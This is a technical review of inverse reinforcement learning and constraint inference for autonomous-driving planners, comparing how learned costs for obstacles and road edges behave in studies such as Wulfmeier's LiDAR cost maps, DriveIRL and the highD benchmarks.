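Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible trajectories, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory whose cost is 1 higher than another's is about 37% as likely. A slightly clumsy drive therefore has a lower probability, but not zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues needed this tolerance because their drivers had no instructions about how to drive.

Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. If the loss is −log P(e), then for any cell x of a cost map

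∂loss/∂c(x) = driver's visits to x − model's expected visits to x

Training moves each cost against this gradient. If the driver crossed a cell once and the model's expected count is 0.2, the gradient is +0.8 and the cell's cost falls. If the driver stayed off a patch of grass where the expected count is 0.3, the gradient is −0.3 and the cost rises. Training stops when the driver's counts match the expected counts everywhere.

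Wulfmeier and colleagues repeat this calculation thousands of times for their LiDAR grids. The network turns a grid into a cost map, and a planning algorithm turns the map into a policy, which gives the probability of each move from each cell. Following the policy forward from the start gives the expected number of visits to each cell. The program subtracts these from the driver's visits and uses the difference to adjust the network's weights. Before training, Wulfmeier and colleagues delete repeated positions so that a driver who waits somewhere doesn't appear to strongly prefer that spot. This also removes most information about speed, which is acceptable for a map of static surroundings.

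Summing over all trajectories works on a small grid with a few possible moves per cell. For trajectories with realistic speeds and steering, planners usually replace the full sum with one over a finite candidate set:

P(sᵢ) = exp(−cost(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−cost(sⱼ))

This function is called a softmax. Philion and Fidler apply it to their 1,000 templates instead of using NMP's margin. They label the template closest to the driver's trajectory as the correct answer and train the network to give it a high probability. The gradient is again a difference in visits, so each update lowers the cost of the labelled template in proportion to 1 − P and raises the cost of every other template in proportion to its own P.

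Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same softmax in DriveIRL, a planner they tested on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL typically chooses among 50 to 150 candidates. Its scorer is a network that takes computed features of each candidate as input, such as the time until the car would hit another road user, so it has no cost map.

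### Why the penalty stops growing

For example, the three candidates might be the driver's own trajectory at a cost of 0, a slower one on the road at a cost of 1, and one that leaves the road. The next update raises the off-road candidate's cost in proportion to its probability.

| Cost of the off-road candidate | Its probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% |

At a cost of 10, the update is more than 6,000 times weaker than at a cost of 1. If the other two costs stay fixed, each additional unit of cost takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Increasing the penalty always lowers the loss, but in practice the penalty stops growing.

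The costs measure how rarely drivers choose a trajectory. If 900 of 1,000 drivers in the same scene drive straight on, 99 slow down and one mounts the verge, the best-fitting costs put the verge trajectory ln(900) ≈ 6.8 above the straight one. If nobody mounts the verge, no finite value fits best, and the penalty depends on how long training lasts and on any limit on the network's weights.

The size of the penalty therefore has no fixed relation to harm. Drivers never steer off a bridge, which would kill the passengers, and they hardly ever drive at walking pace on an empty road, which would only delay them. If both candidates are in the set and drivers never choose either, the softmax raises their costs in the same way.

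Expert demonstrations show that the trajectory a driver chose should rank above the alternatives, but they don't determine how the alternatives rank against each other or how large the penalties should be. That is enough while the planner has a good candidate of the kind that drivers choose. If a blocked lane leaves only candidates that no driver took, such as mounting a verge and hitting a barrier, the demonstrations don't determine which should rank higher. The size of a learned penalty also matters if an engineer adds a hand-written term for comfort or progress, because the penalty must be large enough to outweigh that term.

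A margin gives the penalty a definite scale, but the designer chooses that scale. In the parked-car example, the collision trajectory's cost is 10 higher because γ is 10 and training stops raising the cost once the margin is met. The recorded driving doesn't determine the value of γ either.

DriveIRL further reduces the influence of easy scenes on training. Phan-Minh and colleagues multiply each scene's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the scorer assigns to the labelled candidate. When P is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.01, so training focuses mostly on scenes the scorer still gets wrong. This seems to reduce collisions in such scenes. In closed-loop tests on 1,000 recorded scenarios, the collision rate was 0.001 with the multiplier and 0.004 without it. The other vehicles in these tests repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

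### Feedback near the demonstrated path

Cost learning provides much less feedback than training a network to recognise the drivable area in an image, where every pixel has a correct answer and contributes to the loss. For one moment of driving, NMP's planning loss directly involves seven cells on the driver's trajectory and seven on the worst negative trajectory, out of almost two million. Zeng and colleagues say that learning from this loss alone is slow and difficult, so they also train the backbone through its vehicle-detection branch, using labelled boxes.

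The maximum-entropy gradient covers more cells but is still concentrated near the driver's path. If neither the driver nor the model visits a cell, both visit counts are zero, so the gradient is zero too. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' setup, the model's trajectories have the same start and end points as the driver's, which keeps most of them in the same area. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) call this problem spatially sparse feedback in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*.

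The network still outputs a cost for every unvisited cell by generalising from terrain that looks similar, which is harder far from the car, where LiDAR points are sparse. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner found noise and artificial obstacles in the resulting cost maps. In all their learned maps, extra obstacles began about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations. Beyond that distance, the model's trajectories could still visit cells but the driver's never did, so training raised the costs there. These high costs come from where the researchers cut off the recordings, though someone looking at the map might mistake them for learned obstacle avoidance.

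Sparse feedback also affects the edges of real obstacles. In the original experiments, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that all their learned cost maps blurred the cost there. They attribute this to drivers spending most of their time in the middle of a path, which concentrates training on features of good ground. To get through a tight gap, a car needs the cost to change sharply over a few tens of centimetres.

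To fix this, they later trained the network in two stages. It first learned to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which supplied a target for every cell, and then trained on the demonstrations as before. The hand-written map marked a cell as an obstacle if the LiDAR points in it covered too great a range of heights. Pretraining gave more distinct obstacle boundaries and fewer artificial obstacles. But after pretraining, a high cost in an area no driver visited may come from the height rule. The second stage can correct the rule where drivers contradict it, for example by driving up a slope that the rule marks as an obstacle.

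### The choice of negative trajectories

A cost function can learn to reject a mistake only if training includes something similar. Maximum margin planning and Wulfmeier and colleagues' method find mistakes using the current cost map. If the map assigns too low a cost to a shortcut across the grass, the planner takes the shortcut, and training raises the cost of the grass. The search follows the errors as they change, but it misses a bad trajectory once better ones have a low enough cost.

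NMP relies on random sampling to find the mistakes. Each negative trajectory has a 0.8 probability of not matching the car's actual state of motion. For example, it may start at a random speed that the car could not reach instantly. Zeng and colleagues include these trajectories as easier examples for the network to start with. The trajectories also provide feedback on cells that the car could not reach in that scene, which may help in other scenes where it can.

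Small errors close to the driver's path are harder to correct. A trajectory that clips the kerb 30 centimetres to the right of the driver's has a distance margin of only 0.3 at each step. Among many random negatives, another will nearly always have a larger shortfall, so training with distance alone will rarely correct the cost of clipping the kerb. A label for leaving the road would change this, just as γ changes the priority of the collision with the parked car.

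Researchers can also add mistakes to the training data. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding artificial collision trajectories, drawn through objects known to be solid. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a related method by Shiarlis and colleagues, which looks for behaviour that matches successful demonstrations and differs from recorded failures. It puts most weight on the successes at the start of training. Both approaches need someone to label the failures, because a path through a bollard looks like any other path on the grid.

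The positive example must be chosen as carefully as the negatives. A finite candidate set seldom contains the driver's exact trajectory, so DriveIRL labels the nearest candidate as the positive. If a driver stopped just behind a lorry, the nearest candidate might stop slightly inside it, and training would then reward a collision. To prevent this, Phan-Minh and colleagues first remove candidates that may be unsafe, then choose the nearest of those that remain. Without this step, the collision rate in their tests rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Philion and Fidler also use the nearest template but describe no such check.

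Using the driver's exact trajectory as the positive example avoids that error but creates another. When Phan-Minh and colleagues tried it, the collision rate was 0.012 and the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.553. They point out that human trajectories come from a different distribution than the generated candidates, and that no human trajectory is available when the car drives itself. A scorer that takes whole trajectories as input could learn to recognise small signs of human driving, which would not help it choose among generated candidates.

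### Demonstrations alone, or something more

Whether a road or obstacle penalty was learned from expert driving depends on what other information was used in training. The type of objective isn't enough to determine this, because margin and softmax objectives are both used with and without such information.

| Training objective | Outside information about roads or obstacles |
|---|---|
| Distance margin only (Khurana and colleagues' imitation baseline) | None |
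| Distance margin with γ (Zeng and colleagues) | Vehicle boxes and traffic rules |
| Distance margin with a free-space penalty (Khurana and colleagues) | Later LiDAR sweeps from the same drive |
| Maximum entropy on a grid (Wulfmeier and colleagues) | None |
| Maximum entropy after pretraining (Wulfmeier and colleagues) | A hand-written cost map |
| Softmax over templates (Philion and Fidler) | None |
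| Softmax over generated candidates (Phan-Minh and colleagues) | A safety check on the training label, and inputs computed from a map and tracked objects |

The planners in the three rows marked "None" also work without an HD map, so they had to detect any road edges from LiDAR or camera data. They are the most direct tests of learning from demonstrations, though whether demonstrations could identify a constraint even in principle is a separate question.

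The free-space penalty gets its information from LiDAR rather than from human labels or the driver's choices. Khurana and colleagues use sweeps recorded in the seconds after the planning moment to see which space was free, and add a penalty to the margin of any candidate that leaves it. The penalty covers walls and trees as well as vehicles, but it would do little for road edges, because the space above a flat lawn registers as free just as the space above tarmac does.

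In DriveIRL, most of the information from outside the expert demonstrations enters before the loss is computed. The generator uses the map to build candidates along the planned route, and those that start off the centreline return to it. A hand-written filter then removes any candidate that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of a vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard and the car followed the candidate for one second before braking firmly. The scorer also receives the time to collision as an input. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed that feature, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

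The scorer's six features cover time to collision, the vehicle ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, continuity with the car's recent movement, and the speed limit. None measures the distance to a road edge or whether the car is on the road. Phan-Minh and colleagues excluded recordings in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. Since the scorer has no direct information about the road edge and no off-road candidates to reject, DriveIRL's success in staying on the road must come almost entirely from its map and generator.

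## What demonstrations can reveal about a forbidden region

Suppose a straight road has a wall along its left side and an empty, level lot along its right. Every recorded driver stays on the road, so the recordings give the same evidence about the wall and the lot. A cost function that assigns 100 to the wall and 1 to the lot makes the road the lowest-cost route, and so does one with the two numbers swapped. But if a fallen tree blocks the road, the swapped function would rank driving into the wall as better than crossing the lot.

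In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) point out that an expert may never visit a place because it is forbidden or merely because it offers little reward, and that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish the two. Recording more drivers on the same road doesn't help separate these cases.

Even if we knew exactly how likely the expert was to take each action in each situation, we could determine the reward only up to potential shaping, according to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That is, we could assign any number to each place and add the change in that number to the cost of each move, and the new costs would fit the expert's behavior equally well. For example, we could add 5 to the cost of driving onto the lot and subtract 5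 from the cost of driving off it. The two changes cancel on any route that crosses the lot, so the apparent penalty for entering it doesn't affect the ranking of routes between two points on the road.

### When avoidance is informative

Avoiding a place is evidence against it only if the expert had something to gain by entering. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges on the way to a goal. The reward favours arriving quickly and the lower bridge is shorter, yet the expert takes the upper one because, in the real world, a lion occupies the lower bridge. The simulator doesn't include the lion, but a learner that knows the reward can infer from the expert's detour that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge.

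If the road bends around the wall, a route through the wall would be shorter, so every driver who follows the bend gives evidence that the wall is forbidden. Cutting through the lot on the outside of the bend would still not shorten the route, so avoiding it reveals almost nothing. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses the same principle, relying on the expert's optimality to learn collision avoidance for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

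This inference requires knowing what the expert wanted. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to tell whether observed behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or both. They therefore assume that the reward is given, as most work in this area does. Nobody has a complete reward function for human driving. If drivers avoid a legal gravel shortcut because it is bumpy, but the assumed reward counts only travel time, the method will mark the gravel as forbidden.

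### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a nominal model of the environment and the known reward, without the unknown constraints. As in maximum-entropy training, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Adding a constraint removes every trajectory that violates it. If the removed trajectories had a combined probability of p, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trajectory.

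Suppose that on the straight road, going through the wall or across the lot earns 4 units less reward than staying on the road. At the bend, going through the wall would earn 2 units more than following the road, and crossing the lot would still earn 4 less. The nominal model then predicts these choices for a driver without constraints:

| Route | Straight road | Bend around the wall |
|---|---|---|
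| Along the road | 96% | 12% |
| Through the wall | 2% | 88% |
| Across the lot | 2% | 0.2% |

All the real drivers stay on the road, both on the straight road and at the bend. On the straight road, forbidding either the wall or the lot raises the predicted probability of staying on the road from 96% to 98%. At the bend, forbidding the wall raises it from 12% to 98%, while forbidding the lot hardly changes it.

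The algorithm first computes what share of the nominal model's trajectories enter each state, use each action or show each feature. It discards any candidate constraint that a demonstration violates and adopts the remaining one with the largest share. Then it recomputes the shares with the new constraint in place and repeats. The constraints chosen by this greedy procedure remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

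The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop. Forbidding any unvisited place makes the demonstrations at least slightly more likely, so without a limit the best-fitting answer is to forbid everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next constraint reduces the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated trajectories, by no more than a threshold. A constraint that removes probability p reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). Their main results use a threshold of 0.1, so p must exceed about 9.5%. The method therefore concludes that a region is forbidden only if an unconstrained driver would enter it at least about one time in ten. The wall at the bend easily meets this condition, but neither the wall nor the lot on the straight road does.

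In a simulated grid world with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the agents would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells it covered, and also marked three empty cells. An equivalent driving experiment would need recordings of people driving on the same road with the kerb removed.

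The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one driver mounts a kerb to let an ambulance pass, the algorithm can no longer select any constraint that would rule out that trajectory.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so an algorithm can't check every state. Anwar and colleagues instead train a network that gives each state-action pair a value ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They multiply the values along a trajectory, so a single forbidden step brings the product close to zero.

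Training alternates between two stages. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the known reward under the current constraint. The second raises ζ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the policy's. If the policy cuts through the wall at the bend, ζ falls there and the policy has to find another route. Where the policy and the expert behave alike, the changes cancel. Another term pulls ζ towards 1 to keep the forbidden region small.

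Anwar and colleagues tested constraint learning on a simulated four-legged robot that could walk backwards more easily than forwards but was not allowed to go more than three units backwards. Their method and a baseline adapted from adversarial imitation learning both matched the expert's performance. They then applied the learned constraints to two other robots, one of them a copy of the first with two legs disabled. Both robots performed as well as an expert with the constraint from their method. With the baseline's constraint, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored constraints, apparently because it forbade too much. The two constraints had reproduced the original behaviour equally well, so matching the demonstrations is weak evidence that a learned constraint is correct.

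*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) found the same tendency in grid worlds. Most of the methods tested learned to behave much like the expert but usually inferred a forbidden region larger than the true one.

### Several tasks with a shared constraint

Demonstrations with different destinations help distinguish a forbidden region from one that drivers merely had no reason to enter. If one recorded driver parks in an empty lot, the lot is evidently permitted, whereas no driver goes through a wall, whatever the destination. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks that each have their own known reward, and looks for one constraint that fits the experts' behaviour in all of them. A place that any expert crosses should then be permitted in every task.

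In a simulated maze whose walls a robot could pass through with a penalty, one method approximately recovered the walls from demonstrations of ten tasks. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint works for new tasks. Under the first, the constraint can be recovered exactly except for its scale, but this requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400 policies. Each expert must also be optimal for its task and limited by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. They consider this too strong a requirement for realistic problems.

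The second condition is that the training tasks come from the same distribution as the new tasks and that there are enough of them. The constraint is then guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the experts on average. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it gives little assurance in rare situations, such as squeezing past a crashed lorry.

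Recorded drivers have many destinations, but they can reach nearly all of them by road, so they would rarely benefit from leaving it. A large driving dataset may therefore contain much less variety useful for inferring the road constraint than demonstrations of ten tasks in a maze.

Demonstrations also vary because drivers have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups by preference, such as cautious and aggressive drivers. It accepts a constraint only if the constraint makes the demonstrations in every group more likely. If only the cautious drivers avoid the fast lane, the method treats this as a preference. But if no group has a reason to enter the empty lot, adding more groups gives little evidence about whether the lot is forbidden.

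### When the road or the car changes

A new task may also change what happens when the car steers or brakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of expert behaviour, a learned reward cannot be guaranteed to work under such changes.

Suppose a car driving close to the edge of a dry road leaves the road one time in 100. A cost of 100 for leaving the road then averages 1 each time the car drives near the edge. A flat cost of 1 for driving near the edge has the same average, so demonstrations on dry roads can't distinguish the two. If ice raises the chance of leaving the road to one in two, the first cost averages 50 and the second is still 1.

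Demonstrations by several experts in different conditions can reduce this ambiguity, but they may not be enough if the experts are only approximately optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the reward learned from such experts performs very poorly in a new environment.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies a related problem. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Experts avoid these states as well as the failure itself, so the learned constraint forbids both. For example, a car heading for a wall at 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a constraint learned from such driving would forbid being any closer at that speed. On ice, where the car might brake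 at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need about 56 metres, so the same constraint would allow positions from which a crash is unavoidable.

### Constraint inference on the highway

The main driving test of these methods comes from Liu and colleagues, who built a simulated environment from highD, a dataset of vehicle movements on German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each one, a learned policy drives one car among the recorded traffic. Since nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, they chose two themselves, a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres to other cars. The demonstrations therefore come from artificial experts, which were given these limits and trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from human drivers.

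| Method | Runs violating the speed limit | Runs violating the distance limit | Reward before any violation (speed, distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 14% | 19% | −19.1, −17.0 |
| Binary classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3, 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy (Anwar and colleagues) | 31% | 41% | 1.0, 2.2 |
| Distribution over constraints (Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 31% | −0.9, 4.6 |

Adversarial imitation had the lowest violation rates, but it earned far less reward and left the road significantly more often than the other methods. Liu and colleagues also report that the methods could not prevent collisions, especially in the tests with the distance limit.

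The violation rates are hard to interpret on their own. Baert and colleagues point out that the limits were arbitrary and that the car sometimes violates them at the start of a scenario, so even an expert trained on the true limits can't avoid every violation. Their method, which accounts for unpredictable traffic, did much better than the others in the same environment.

The benchmark doesn't test whether demonstrations reveal the road edge, because its task already requires the car to reach its destination without leaving the road or colliding. The methods have to infer only the speed and distance limits. Staying on the road was not a strict constraint even for the artificial experts. When Liu and colleagues tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres, the expert frequently drove off the road to keep that distance.

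Gaurav and colleagues also used highD. Their method learns a soft constraint, which allows occasional violations as long as trajectories satisfy it on average. It inferred which combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead should have a high cost. It gave a high cost to fewer of the combinations in the expert data than two earlier methods did. This comparison helps check whether a method forbids normal driving, but it doesn't show that the combinations the experts avoided were unsafe.

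### Constraints learned from supplied labels

Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, apply constraint learning directly to a planner that scores candidates. Their network represents lanes and road users as sequences of connected line segments. It gives each candidate trajectory s a reward r(s) for resembling the expert's and a constraint value c(s) between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing s is proportional to c(s) · exp(r(s)), which is equivalent to using the cost

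cost(s) = −r(s) − ln c(s)

A value of exactly 0 would rule the trajectory out, but the network's output function only approaches 0, so the penalty is finite. A value of 0.01, for example, adds 4.6 to the cost.

Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues describe their method as extracting constraints from expert trajectories, but most of the information about what is forbidden comes from labels. In training, they label a candidate 0 if it leads to a collision, goes off the map or leaves the car stuck when a safe way forward exists. They label the candidate closest to the expert's trajectory 1 and leave the rest unlabeled. The 0 labels avoid the ambiguity between the wall and the lot, because they don't depend on whether anyone had a reason to go there.

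They tested the planner in closed loop on InD, a dataset of junctions without traffic lights, and on TrafficJams, which covers congested motorways. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Violations labelled in training | InD: collisions | InD: outside the road | TrafficJams: collisions | TrafficJams: outside the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 0.3% |
| Collision | 22.9% | 0.2% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
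| Collision and leaving the map | 23.1% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Collision, leaving the map and getting stuck | 24.6% | 0.0% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The labels reduced collisions, but the car still collided in more than a fifth of scenarios in every version. Adding labels for leaving the map reduced the already rare road departures to zero. Even without any constraint labels, the planner received lane centrelines as input and used the map to choose the points its candidates should reach, so its low rate of road departures doesn't show that it learned from the expert to avoid the road edge.

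## Static obstacles and road edges: tests of costs learned from LiDAR

A golf cart on a footpath passes close to bollards, bike racks, tree trunks and flights of steps that a car in its lane rarely meets. Its drivers would often gain by going straight through, so their detours are evidence of what they avoid. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave their networks no lane map, so any penalty the networks learned had to be based on the height and visibility data in the LiDAR grid. Systems built since 2016 have replaced those inputs, but the study is still one of the clearest attempts to measure an obstacle penalty learned from demonstrations alone.

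### Bollards, kerbs and trees in Milton Keynes

The drivers went out every two weeks for a year and covered more than 120 kilometres. Wulfmeier and colleagues cut the recordings into trajectories about 15 metres long, trained on 95% of them and tested on the rest. They compared three networks (plain, pooling, and multi-scale, which combines the other two) with the hand-made cost their vehicles used at the time.

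Two of the scores below measure how well each cost predicts human driving. The negative log-likelihood is lower when the cost makes the driver's trajectory more probable. The path distance is the average gap between the driver's path and paths sampled from the model.

| Cost | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance | Drivable paths rejected at a threshold that admits no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
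| Plain network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |

All three networks predicted the drivers' behaviour better than the hand-made cost. But a network can predict well just by favouring the middle of the path, so the last column tests the obstacle penalty more directly. In that test, a trajectory counts as drivable if its cost stays below a threshold.

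Demonstrations can't determine that threshold. Nobody in the recordings hit anything, so any threshold above the highest recorded path cost fits the data. If the recorded paths have costs between 3 and 9, a threshold of 10 accepts them all, but so does 1,000, which may also accept a path through a wall. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore added artificial trajectories that ran into objects visible in the LiDAR and camera data, and set the threshold so that it rejected all of them.

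The test thus fixes accepted collisions at zero and measures how many good paths each cost function rejects. The pooling network rejected all of them, so at least one collision path had a cost no higher than that of the lowest-cost good path. Yet it predicted the drivers' behavior almost as well as the plain network. Wulfmeier and colleagues could often easily get the share of accepted collisions below 5%, but eliminating the last few sharply increased the number of good paths rejected.

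The blurred cost around obstacles probably explains part of this. If the cost rises gradually over a metre, a path that clips a bollard and one that passes beside it have similar total costs, so no threshold separates them well. The hand-made cost has sharp boundaries, but it rejects many good paths because it is designed to block unseen cells and widen every obstacle.

The threshold may not hold for new collisions, because the same artificial paths were used to set and test it. The results also aren't broken down by obstacle, so it's unclear whether the network recognised kerbs as reliably as walls. The test doesn't cover road edges that a car can cross without a collision, such as the edge of a flat lawn.

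The learned cost was much more robust to a misaligned sensor than the hand-made cost. Tilting one of the cart's two scanners by one degree puts its points about 20 centimetres too high or too low at a distance of 12 metres. Cells that contain points from both scanners then have a large height variance, so the hand-made rule marks flat ground as an obstacle. With this fault, the hand-made cost rejected 97.1% of drivable paths and the multi-scale network rejected 52.5%. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that the network can distinguish the false pattern from a real wall because drivers in the training data often crossed terrain that produced it. The same reasoning suggests that the network would make more errors if a scanner became misaligned after training.

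A high variance doesn't always lead to a high cost. Pedestrians appear as bright spots in the variance layer but are missing from the learned cost maps. This suited the cart's planner, which first finds a path through the static scene and then adjusts its speed for anything that moves.

### Starting from a hand-made cost map

In the follow-up study, Wulfmeier and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map. This improved the path distance from 0.218 to 0.182, but the negative log-likelihood only slightly, from 47.5 to 46.8. The hand-made cost had a path distance of 0.286 and a negative log-likelihood of 56.4. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the follow-up study used shorter trajectories.

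Pretraining made a larger difference when the network had to separate drivable paths from collision paths. Precision is the share of accepted paths that are drivable, and recall is the share of drivable paths that the cost accepts. The hand-made cost had high precision but low recall. The network without pretraining found many more of the drivable paths but also accepted more collision paths. With pretraining, its precision came close to that of the hand-made cost, and its recall remained far higher.

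Wulfmeier and colleagues also examined places where the hand-made rule fails. The rule treats a cell as an obstacle if the range of heights in it exceeds a limit. A steep ramp can exceed the limit even though the cart can climb it, and so can an underpass, because the cell contains points from both floor and ceiling. A flight of stairs may pass as free ground because each cell may contain only a small step.

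After both stages of training, the network gave slopes a low cost and stairs a high one. Drivers had contradicted the rule on slopes. Where the rule had treated stairs as free space, their high cost must have come from the second stage, in which drivers went around them. The evidence consists of pictures of selected scenes, so it doesn't show how often the network gets stairs right.

The study gives no separate error rate for flat grass, which the cart should also avoid. This is the most important omission for a road car, because many road edges are tarmac beside flat grass.

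Pretraining did not remove the false obstacles beyond 13 metres. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat this as a choice about how far to trust the sensors. Trusting them only to 13 metres may be acceptable for a slow cart, but a car at 15 metres per second covers that distance in less than a second.

### Holes that drivers avoid or cross

In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) varied the demonstrations without altering the scenes. They recorded 2,388 off-road scenes with a LiDAR scanner and stored each as a 25 m × 25 m grid, with the height of the highest point in each cell. They used maximum-entropy training to learn four cost functions from 320 scenes each. One was learned from scenes containing only straight, flat road, and the other three from scenes with holes in the road.

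| Demonstrations | Learned cost of a hole |
|---|---|
| Normal driving on flat road | No effective penalty: planned paths cross holes |
| Drivers avoid holes | Higher than flat road |
| Paths cross holes only when these block the way | Lower than flat road |
| Paths cross every hole on the road | Lower still |

The first two rows use real driving. For the other two, Zhu and colleagues imagined a vehicle that could cross holes and drew its trajectories on the recorded scenes. Trees and bushes had a high cost in all four cases. The cost of a hole depended on the demonstrator, even though the hole had the same shape in the LiDAR data each time.

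The method therefore recovers drivers' preferences, and uses geometry only to recognise what they prefer or avoid. This can be useful, because a hole that would trap a small car may be harmless to a large truck. It also means that a cost learned on good roads can be wrong about hazards missing from the recordings. The network trained on flat road had learned to avoid trees, but it planned trajectories straight into holes.

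The third row shows that learned costs can get even the preference wrong. A driver who crosses a hole only when it blocks the way evidently prefers flat road, so the hole should cost more than flat road and less than the alternatives. But the learned map gave it a lower cost than flat road. One possible reason is that the demonstrations visited holes more often than the model predicted, and each mismatch lowers the cost of cells that look like holes. Zhu and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method can learn different behaviours, and say that finding the best cost map was not their aim.

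They also built the car's heading and steering limits into the planning step, which Wulfmeier and colleagues had left out. In the scenes where drivers avoided holes, this reduced the distance between planned and demonstrated paths from 7.22 to 4.20. That distance measures path similarity, and most of the evidence about the hole penalty itself is again visual.

### Naming the surfaces first

A network can also receive the type of each surface directly. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov, 2020) describes a system that first builds a semantic map, which stores the probability that each cell is road, pavement, building or another class. A separate network then turns those probabilities into costs.

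Cameras label each LiDAR point with a class, and every new point updates the cell's score for class k:

h_k = log [P(class k) / P(free)]

The map combines many uncertain observations over time by adding to a class's score for evidence in its favor and subtracting for evidence against it. Training then adjusts the costs to make the expert's moves probable.

Wang and colleagues first tested their method in a grid world with known true costs of 0.5 for lawn, 1 for an empty tile, 10 for lava and 100 for a wall. The learned costs were high for walls and lava and low for lawn. On the larger grids, the agent reached its goal in 95.6% of cases, compared with 86.3% for a version of the Milton Keynes method.

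They then trained on three towns in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested in another. The simulator's autopilot provided the demonstrations. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal without hitting a pavement or another obstacle.

| Input to the cost network | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Height, height variance and visibility | 89% |
| The same, plus a count of points in each class | 87% |
| Semantic map built up over time | 93% |

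The semantic map gave pavements a higher cost than road, a ranking learned from the demonstrations. The position of the edge came from the class labels. Using labels to locate the edge helps with a flat verge, which a camera can distinguish from tarmac even if a height grid can't.

The gains in CARLA are small. Each town has at most 100 recorded trajectories, so four percentage points is about four runs. Adding the class counts without the map made the older method slightly worse, and Wang and colleagues think it may have overfit the extra inputs. The simulated towns also had no other traffic. Planners for public roads have since moved towards networks that build their own BEV features, and often towards labels from rule checkers.

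### Costs for unfamiliar ground

A trained network gives every cell a cost, even a cell unlike anything in its training data. To detect such cases, *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained 16 cost networks on about an hour of off-road driving. The networks tend to disagree more on rarely visited terrain than on familiar ground.

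The planner needs a single cost per cell, so it combines the 16 values using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst part of a distribution:

CVaR_ν = average of the costs above the ν-quantile

If 14 of 16 networks give a cell a cost of 2 and the other two give it 10, the plain average is 3. At ν = 0.75, CVaR averages only the four highest values (10, 10, 2 and 2), which gives 6. If all 16 networks give the cell a cost of 2, the average and CVaR are both 2. A cautious setting therefore raises the cost only of cells where the networks' estimates differ.

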